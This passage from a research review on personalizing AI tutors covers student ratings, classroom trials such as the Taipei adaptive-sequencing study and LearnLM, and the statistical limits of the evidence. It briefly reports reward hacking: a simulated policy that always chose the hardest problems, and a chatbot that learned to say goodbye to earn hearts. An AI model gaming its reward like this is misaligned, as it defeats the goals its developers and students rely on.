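The negative weights push the model away from the opposite styles. On 100 requests that asked for two qualities, these mixtures had a 70% win rate over a prompt describing both, while a simple average of the two relevant adapters had a 50% win rate. The researchers chose some of the weights using half of these requests, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones. They didn't test mixtures in tutoring.

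### Which methods fit the individual student

| Method | Source of the reward | What the tutor adapts to |
|---|---|---|
| Sonkar and colleagues | GPT-4's teaching decisions | The current conversation |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | A predicted next answer and GPT-4o's marks | The current conversation |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | A simulated student's later attempts and LLM judges | The current conversation |
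| Ranjan and colleagues | One professor's comments and preferences | The professor's style |
| Song and colleagues | Labels from experts or language models | A student profile, if the prompt contains one |
| *PEARL* | A reward model trained on Gemini's scores | The student's apparent understanding |
| Shen and colleagues | Simulated students' reactions | The student's preferred style, re-estimated after each reply |

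Most of these methods are meant to make a better tutor for everyone. Such a tutor still adapts to each student by choosing hints that match the student's mistakes, and PEARL explicitly rewards this. But a student who has had 50 lessons gets the same tutor as a newcomer, unless the system also keeps a memory or a profile.

PLF comes closer because it infers what a particular student wants, but it doesn't train on that student either. Each adapter learned from simulated students' reactions to about 25,600 replies, and a real student's replies would only help choose between the finished adapters. The student would therefore need to give very little feedback, but PLF can't learn a way of teaching that nobody prepared in advance.

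Training a tutor on one student's own results would be much harder. GRPO compares eight lessons on the same problem, each starting from the same state of knowledge. This works with a simulated student, which can be reset before each lesson, but a real student would remember the earlier ones. A developer could instead compare lessons on different problems, but a student who takes one test a week produces only about 40 results in a school year. If the tutor used one teaching style before half of those tests and a second style before the rest, the developer could reliably detect a difference only if one style raised the student's scores by about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect.

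## Whether students' ratings show how much they learn

A weekly test produces too few results per student to train a tutor, but each student could rate several replies in a single lesson. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a programming course at Berkeley that invited students to rate the AI tutor's feedback after every failed submission. Students rated about 38% of the feedback in the sample, whereas Google's programmers rated 0.6% of Cider Chat's replies. Training a tutor on such ratings would be safe only if students gave higher ratings to the replies that taught them more.

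### Learning more and feeling it less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared students' ratings with their test scores in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the 12th week of each course, they randomly split the students between two rooms. In one room, an instructor lectured and solved example problems while students followed along. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before their instructor gave the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next class, so each of the 149 students experienced both. Both methods used the same slides and handouts.

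At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. Test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to move an average student above about two thirds of those who had heard the lecture. But students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes.

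Part of the reason seems to be that students can easily mistake a smooth explanation for understanding. Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students, and 15 of them found the active classes disjointed. Interviewees took an "effective" instructor to be one who was clear, organized and smooth, and students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more. Students who knew more physics beforehand were better at judging their own learning. That is a problem for tutors, because the students who most need help may give the least reliable ratings.

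Students took the test right after class, so it didn't measure what they remembered later. Inside Higher Ed also reported criticism of the statistics and of the multiple-choice questions, although Deslauriers replied that such questions can test more than low-level skills. The pattern doesn't always hold. In a randomized trial described in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because they were more advanced and could judge their learning better.

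### Unrestricted chatbots in Turkish classrooms

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then students practised it and took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

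The researchers assigned about 50 classes to three conditions. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, whose prompt included correct solutions, common mistakes and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. For the chatbot groups, the scores below are the control group's average plus each chatbot's estimated effect.

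| Group | Practice score | Exam score | How students thought they did in the exam, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4% | 32.1% | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | About the same |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | Better |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, in relative terms. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no detectable difference to exam scores. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 with the same main figures.

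In surveys reported in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with either chatbot overestimated how much it had helped them. Students with GPT Base scored lower on the exam than the control group but didn't think they had learned less or done worse. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. They also considered the practice more useful than the control group did, and would have given up about 3.7 more minutes of exam time to have a chatbot's help, compared with 2.2 more minutes for students with GPT Base.

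The working paper suggests that students used GPT Base mainly to copy answers. When the researchers gave it each practice problem ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores, but its reasoning errors had no detectable further effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they would probably have repeated some of the errors on the exam.

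No student in the experiment tried both tutors, but their ratings might have favoured GPT Tutor, which gave hints and was the better of the two for learning. However, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its prompt, while GPT Base, which gave answers, was wrong about half the time. Today's chatbots would make far fewer mistakes on high-school mathematics, so students might now prefer a tutor that gives answers.

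### What programming students call helpful

Niousha and colleagues looked at ratings of individual replies from a GPT-4 tutor. They sampled 10,235 submissions to ten programming problems, from 681 students in fall 2024 and 958 in fall 2025. Students used a different version of the tutor each semester. GPT-4.1 judged which sentences in each reply had influenced the student's next edit, whether the student had applied them correctly, and whether the reply met eight standards of good teaching.

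The researchers then used 3,869 student ratings to estimate which of these measures predicted that a student would call the reply helpful. These are the estimates when the model includes all the measures together:

| Difference between replies | Change in the odds of a "helpful" rating |
|---|---|
| Student used every sentence instead of none | +54% |
| Student applied all the advice they used correctly, instead of none | +19% |
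| Reply gave correct, relevant guidance | +42% |
| Reply identified the mistake | −41% |
| Reply withheld the answer | −19%, not statistically significant |

Four other teaching standards, such as whether the reply made the next step clear, had no significant effect. Every reply met the standard for tone, so tone couldn't predict anything. Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' ratings are more closely tied to what students do with feedback than to the quality of the teaching.

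Neither the two measures of students' actions nor the teaching standards explain much about why students rate one reply above another. On a measure of fit where 0 means a model predicts no better than the average, the two measures of actions scored 0.0047 and the teaching standards scored 0.0048. The highest rating was also worded "helpful, all fixed", so it partly reflects whether the code worked. The study did not test how much students learned.

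Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, tested questions that invite students to reflect on their work when they ask for a hint. They ran two randomized trials in an online master's course in data science at the University of Michigan. In the first, some of the 34 students saw an optional question about their work before they received a hint from GPT-4. These students rated 54% of their hints helpful, compared with 61% for students who got hints without a question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.796).

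The second trial compared a question that asked students what the bug might be with a longer version that also asked how it affected the program and how they might fix it. Students who received the longer version were more likely to suggest a fix (p = 0.002) but less likely to call the hint helpful (p = 0.017). If students called about 60% of the 381 rated hints helpful overall, the test statistic implies a gap of roughly 12 percentage points in helpfulness ratings. Students who received the longer version were no more or less likely to solve the problem on their next submission.

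This is weaker evidence against ratings than the paper's title suggests. The second trial asked every student a reflection question, so it can't show that reflection itself lowers satisfaction. The hints may also have differed, because the system used what students wrote to generate them. The 381 ratings came from at most 64 students, but the statistical test treated them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Neither trial measured whether students learned more from the better reflections.

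### Would training on ratings produce a tutor that gives answers?

Choi and colleagues argue that RLHF is a poor fit for education because students' preferences often favour convenience over effort. But training would produce a tutor that gives answers only if students rated answers higher than hints. The Berkeley ratings are the most direct evidence on this, and they showed no significant preference for answers.

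A preference too small to detect in a survey can still matter in training. If a reward model learned the estimate in the table, it would score replies that withhold the answer 0.206 lower. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the top of the usual range, training would then multiply the odds of revealing the answer by e^(0.206/0.1), or about 7.8. The 2024 tutor revealed the answer in 6% of its replies, and that share would rise to about 34%. The true preference could be larger, or could favour hints. Across the 95% confidence interval, the share after training ranges from 2% to 93%.

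That calculation assumes that replies differ only in whether they reveal the answer, but a tutor might give hints that students like as much as answers. The 2025 Berkeley tutor revealed the answer in only 0.35% of replies, and students rated it higher than the 2024 version. Different students used the two versions, but the result still shows that a tutor can withhold answers and get good ratings.

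A tutor that learns from students' messages may be pushed more strongly toward giving answers than one that learns from their ratings. In the Turkish experiment, 31% of students' first messages to GPT Base simply asked for the answer.

In the Harvard experiment, both groups received the same full solutions, but only one tried the problems first. A tutor trained on ratings might therefore also learn to give smooth explanations before students have had to think. Penalizing it for revealing the final answer might not prevent this. Meta's chatbot similarly learned to say goodbye to earn hearts, but an unnecessary explanation is much harder to notice.

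### Keeping students at work

The case for using ratings is that a tutor can't teach students who have stopped using it. As *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* points out, students who don't engage with a task gain nothing from it. If one tutor taught twice as much per problem as another, but students gave up after five problems instead of 15, they would learn a third less from the first tutor. The Harvard students were in scheduled classes, which are harder to leave than a chatbot.

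None of these experiments measured whether less satisfied students gave up sooner, so the size of this effect is unknown. Satisfaction also doesn't guarantee useful work, since students can be happy copying answers. A developer could reject any version of the tutor whose ratings fell below a minimum, then choose among the rest by how much students learned. Differences in ratings above the minimum wouldn't affect the choice.

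Ratings may also become more accurate if students know what to expect. In another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining why active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of students said their view of its effectiveness had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped. There was no comparison group, so experience with the classes may account for some of the change. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall evaluations rose in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to active learning. A tutor could explain why it withholds answers, and a developer could give less weight to ratings from the first few weeks.

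### Signals that could replace ratings

Other measures are closer to learning, but they cost students more or have loopholes of their own.

| Signal | Cost to the student | How a tutor could raise it without teaching more |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A click | Explain smoothly or give the answer |
| Acting on feedback | No extra work | Give an answer to copy |
| Serious attempts | No extra work, but the system must record and judge what the student does | Set easier problems |
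| Later unaided answers | Minutes of work without help | Coach students on nearly identical problems |
| A delayed test | Another session days or weeks later | Rehearse likely test questions |

At Berkeley, whether students acted on feedback predicted their ratings, and tracking this requires nothing extra from them. But students applied the 2024 tutor's advice successfully 68% of the time when it revealed the answer and 51% when it didn't. For the 2025 tutor, the figures were 79% and 53%. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students copied the answers, so rewarding a tutor for successful edits could encourage it to reveal answers, which the reward was meant to discourage.

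Counting serious attempts would exclude messages that only ask for the answer or repeat the question. By that standard, GPT Tutor did much better than GPT Base in the Turkish experiment. Students sent it more messages, spent 13% more time with it and more often proposed their own answers. Yet they did no better in the exam than students who had practised with a textbook. Counting attempts can therefore help identify a tutor that students use just to get answers, but it doesn't show that students learn more with a tutor than without one. Students can also fake effort, so a system that counts attempts would need to distinguish real attempts from random guesses.

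Answers that students later give without help are harder to fake. A tutor could use the Turkish design by switching off its help after a few exercises and setting a related problem. Each problem takes up time when the student might want help, although solving it is also practice. To detect a loss as large as the one GPT Base caused, a developer would need about 420 exam scores from each of two groups, even if the students' results were independent. A large course could supply that many scores but a single student couldn't, so this signal suits a tutor that everyone shares.

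A delayed test is the best check on whether learning lasts, but it is easy to do badly. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a custom chatbot raised students' ratings of their own understanding from 3.9 to 4.3 out of 5, and teachers' marks for their written work from 9.4 to 10.3 out of 12. On a later retention test worth only two points, students averaged 1.7 with the chatbot and 1.5 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). A longer test would measure retention better, but students would have to spend more time on it, and those who had already left the course wouldn't take it.

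## Classroom trials of AI tutors and what they say about personalization

Chung, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and National Taiwan University used one of these signals, serious attempts, to personalize a five-month online Python course without relying on ratings. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports their test of the system with 1,047 students in ten Taipei high schools.

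All the students had the same lecture videos, the same bank of practice problems and a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to withhold answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. One group worked through the problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard within each of the ten modules. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of every problem. At the end, all the students took a written exam at school without devices, and outside graders marked it.

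Among the 770 students in the analysis, the personalized group scored 0.156 standard deviations higher than the fixed-order group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.30. Adjusting for students' backgrounds and schools lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.150. A gain of that size would move an average student above about 56% of the fixed-order group. The analysis excluded students who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others, but dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups.

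Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. The figure is surprising for a five-month course, and Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students had volunteered for the course, whose certificate could help them get into college, and many were highly motivated.

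Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

### How the Taipei algorithm picks the next problem

The algorithm describes a student's knowledge of a module by the number of serious attempts, s, that the student would need on a standard problem. It assumes that s falls with practice towards a floor, c₂:

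s_after = c₂ + (s_before − c₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

The difficulty a runs from 0 for an easy problem to 3 for a very hard one, so harder problems teach more under the formula. The constant τ is the student's learning speed, and c₁ is how far above the floor the student starts.

Nobody can observe these three numbers directly. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of candidates, each with values of c₁, c₂ and τ fitted to an earlier student's record, and gives each candidate a probability. When the student solves a problem, a language model reads the sequence of code submissions and counts those that changed the logic, ignoring corrected typos and reformatting. Each candidate had predicted an average count of

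s_after × (1 + a) × 0.9

and the algorithm raises the probability of the candidates whose predictions fit best. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, one predicting three attempts and the other six. If the student needs seven, the second candidate's probability rises to 86%. Engineers call this method a particle filter and also use it to track moving objects from noisy measurements.

Conversations with the chatbot affect only the starting probabilities. Before each module, another model estimates whether the student is a fast or slow learner, based on earlier solving times, serious attempts and a score for how productively the student used the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does would earn a higher score than asking for the answer.

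To choose a difficulty, the algorithm calculates how much of the student's initial gap remains:

gap = (s − c₂) / c₁

The gap starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The target difficulty is easy while the gap is above 0.6, medium from 0.6 to 0.4, hard from 0.4 to 0.2, and very hard below 0.2. A problem at the target difficulty earns a reward of 1, and each level of mismatch reduces the reward by 0.25. Before every problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible futures for each difficulty, ten problems ahead, and picks the difficulty with the highest average total reward.

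The researchers allowed learning speeds between 0.1 and 0.5. If a student's speed were known to be 0.5, the algorithm would set one easy problem and one medium problem, then move to very hard ones. At a speed of 0.1, it would first set five easy, two medium and two hard problems. In the trial, both groups also had to complete at least two problems at each of the three upper levels, which would slow the faster student down a little.

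This is reinforcement learning because the algorithm chooses a series of actions to maximise a total reward. It isn't RLHF, because the reward doesn't come from people's judgments of the system's output. Chung and colleagues wrote the reward formula and set its thresholds by hand after a pilot study. The algorithm chooses only which of four difficulty levels comes next and never changes the chatbot's weights.

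The formula doesn't include exam scores either. It is based on an older theory that people learn best from problems slightly beyond their current ability, and poorly chosen thresholds would have made the algorithm optimize for the wrong target. Reward hacking is possible here too. When the researchers trained a neural network on the same reward in simulation, it learned to choose the hardest level every time, and they had to increase the penalty for setting hard problems too early.

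### Personal problems or harder problems?

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalized group spent longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, they spent about three more minutes per problem, for a total of about an hour of practice per module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group. In a statistical analysis by Chung and colleagues, the extra time accounted for nearly all of the gain in exam scores. But students chose how long to work, so the analysis can't prove that the extra time caused the gain.

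The personalized group also got harder problems, which makes it hard to tell how much fitting the difficulty to each student mattered. In the researchers' simulations, most of the change from the fixed order was that everyone got harder work. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 3, the fixed order averaged 0.8, because nine of its 15 problems were easy, while the algorithm averaged 2.7. The algorithm also gave fast and slow learners problems of similar difficulty, averaging 2.76 and 2.68. A version given each student's true numbers would have separated them more, at 2.80 and 2.27.

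Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. In their pilot study, which assigned difficulty at random, students who got harder problems didn't do significantly better on the exam. But that analysis covered only 28 students, and the estimated gain was 0.42 standard deviations per level of difficulty with a standard error nearly as large, so it can't rule out a substantial effect. Their argument gets more support from another pilot result, in which harder problems seemed to help students who already knew Python, because such students gained nothing in the main trial. A third group working through a harder fixed sequence of problems would have tested their argument directly.

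It is also unclear how much the conversations contributed. In the simulations, removing everything the language model extracted for the starting estimate, including the chat scores, lowered the algorithm's average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935. Counting serious attempts seems more useful, as this count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for a raw count of submissions.

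The researchers also randomly varied the teaching style in the chatbot's instructions and found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement. Matching the style to the student, as the tutors trained on simulated students' reactions are designed to do, could still help, because the trial assigned styles at random. But the result suggests that which problem a student works on may matter more than how the chatbot teaches it.

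### Tutors who approved every message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) collected a lot of feedback on an AI tutor, nearly all of it from the staff who supervised it. Eedi runs a mathematics platform that offers students written hints and online chats with human tutors. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The researchers assigned each student to hints or tutoring, then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the student saw it.

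Support began when a student got the first question in a unit wrong.

| Outcome after the support | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered that question or a follow-up correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

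The last row is the best measure of learning because students answered that question before receiving any help with the new topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Its ten-point lead over written hints is much more certain. A qualified person approved everything LearnLM sent, so these results don't show how well it would teach alone.

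The 17 supervising tutors reviewed 3,617 drafts, an average of about 213 each. They sent 74.4% unchanged and another 2% or so after changing only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Half of the edits changed 59 characters or fewer. When the tutors later reviewed their changes, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

The researchers asked students only to complete a brief survey after the trial, and 27 did, but the tutors had to judge every message. Fourteen of the 17 tutors named supporting several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, so they evidently found checking drafts quicker than writing replies. One said she had become disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. But these are opinions, and a school deciding whether it could afford such a system would need to know how many minutes of staff time each session took.

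The tutors' edits also produced the kind of data that RLHF uses. A tutor who rewrites a draft prefers the new version to the old one, so the 926 changes could serve as pairwise comparisons. Training on them would teach LearnLM what tutors in general prefer. To teach it about individual students, a developer would have to keep each student's comparisons separate, and most students would have only a few.

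LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, but nothing from earlier sessions. About 44% of the tutors' edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. Another 20% adjusted its tone or persona. One tutor liked to greet returning students by name, which LearnLM couldn't do. The tutors were personalizing the lessons by hand, but the trial can't show how much this helped because every LearnLM session had a supervisor.

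### AI designed for a class

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had 42 instructors decide what their students needed and each design AI tools for a course. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and included 7,200 students, mostly in applied courses such as statistics, optimization and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools that term or wait a term, then compared how much each group's results changed from the classes' past results.

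Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. An analysis of class averages gave 0.26. Both estimates leave out ten class-terms (one term of one class) because students could have used AI in their exams. The exclusion was sensible, but the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

Most of the tools were tailored to the course. The researchers identified 33 types across 30 classes, including assistants that used the course materials to answer questions, practice-exam generators and simulated clients who questioned students' modeling choices. Many also responded to the individual student during a conversation. One quiz followed up on weak answers, and a coaching tool asked students to explain their reasoning before moving on. A career mentor went further, connecting each student's résumé and goals to the course. None of the 33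 types was a tutor trained on individual students' feedback.

Instructors did act on some feedback. Several rewrote their prompts during the term, and four of the 25 interviewed used chat logs to see where students were struggling. Rewriting a prompt needs no training run, but it changes the tool for the whole class. The trial was also too small to show which tools worked, so it is unclear how much, if at all, a résumé-based mentor contributed.

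The improvement didn't show up in course evaluations, where satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a separate survey, about 16 times as many students said the AI had improved their experience as said the AI had worsened it, but only 41% of those invited replied. Students may have liked the tools without rating the course or instructor any higher.

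### What each trial compared

The Taipei trial measured what personalized sequencing added to an AI tutor that both groups had, whereas the university trial measured what AI tools added to an ordinary course. A larger effect in one trial therefore doesn't mean that its tutor was more personalized.

A four-week trial of Medly, a commercial AI tutor for science exams in English schools, also doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to use Medly or to revise with materials of their choice. Medly looks for a student's weak areas and adjusts the difficulty as the student works. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but 31% of the 929 students who took the first test didn't take the second, and more of the dropouts were in the control group. Medly also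 gave students structured lessons and marked their written answers, so any of these features could have produced the gain.

An ordinary chatbot can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students in the AI group could use a ChatGPT account that the researchers had already logged in, so the chatbot did not rely on any history with the student. The AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test right afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later.

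| Trial | What it compared | Main learning result | What adapted to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Adaptive or fixed problem order, with the same tutor | +0.15 SD | Difficulty of the next problem |
| The LearnLM Team | Supervised LearnLM or a human tutor | +5.5 points, interval −1.4 to 12.4 | Replies, with adjustments by a human tutor |
| Li and colleagues | Instructor-designed AI now or a term later | +0.32 SD | Mostly replies within a conversation |
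| Harrison and colleagues | Medly or students' own revision | +0.33 SD | Practice topics and difficulty |
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT allowed or forbidden | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 after a week | Replies within a conversation |

Only the Taipei trial held the tutor constant and varied the personalization. Its effect was the smallest of the four in standard deviations, as expected, since the control group also had an AI tutor.

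### What reviews of the research found

Few studies follow personalization from an estimate of the student to a measured result. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) examines 88 studies of conversational tutors. Twenty estimated what the student knew or needed, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did. Only nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured an outcome for the student or task.

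Ten of the 88 studies measured learning in real people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others were not designed to measure learning because they examined a single component, such as a simulated student. Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach, depending on how they structure the help and whether students engage with it.

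Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found that 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education could test cause and effect. They report in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. They consider adaptive sequencing promising, largely because of the Taipei trial.

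Several of the 52 studies offer evidence on how a tutor should adapt. In one, Rotter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when 105 university students in Spain could consult a chatbot during reading tasks. These students scored higher on the final test than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. Another study sent personalized GPT-4o messages to students in an online economics course in Türkiye with 28,833 students. The messages raised midterm scores slightly but had no detectable effect on final exam scores. The comparison group got no such messages, so even the midterm gain may have come from extra contact rather than personalization.

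The review also gives reason to doubt that a good tutor always withholds answers. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students either immediate answers with explanations or a series of hints before the answer. Students who got immediate answers scored higher afterwards, although those who got hints felt more encouraged and independent. The Turkish experiment supports withholding answers, but its unrestricted chatbot was often wrong and many students simply asked it for answers. A reward that penalizes every revealed answer, like those used to train several tutors on simulated students, could therefore discourage explanations that would have helped.

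Here too, students' preferences were an unreliable guide to how much they learned. In a study of 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England, those who used only a chatbot to study a text understood and remembered less than those who took notes. The pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

### The missing comparison

None of these five trials compared a tutor trained on each student's own feedback with the same tutor without that training. According to the Stanford review's summaries, none of its 52 studies did either. The review relies mainly on preprints and covers work up to June 2026, so such a trial could exist elsewhere.

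The Taipei trial is the closest available evidence, but it doesn't show how well personal RLHF would work in a classroom. Its algorithm inferred students' ability from how they worked, whereas personal RLHF would learn what they liked from their judgments. A student who needs harder problems may want easier ones, and the two systems would then favor different problems. The trial also changed what students practised, while most personalized training changes how a chatbot answers.

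A direct test of personalization would need three groups of students, all rating the same tutor equally often, so that the act of rating couldn't explain any difference. The first group would keep a tutor trained only on pooled feedback. The second would get a version personalized with their own ratings, and the third a version personalized with another student's ratings. All three would then take an unaided exam, and another some weeks later. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit over the first group would come from the extra training, not its fit to the student.

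Researchers would need about 700 students in each group, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for earlier scores, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Taipei's 0.15 standard deviations. They would need about 6,300 in each group to detect a difference of 0.05. A difference of 0.05 may be more realistic, because in PRISM-X personal training added little to what pooled training had already achieved.

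A course like Taipei's could supply enough ratings. Its students usually completed 15 problems in each of ten modules. If they rated the tutor's help after each problem as often as the Berkeley students rated feedback, 38% of the time, each would give about 57 ratings over the course. If they rated it only as often as Google's programmers did, each would give about one. Even at the Berkeley rate, collecting 20 ratings would take more than three modules, so the personalized tutor could make a difference only in the last two thirds of the course.
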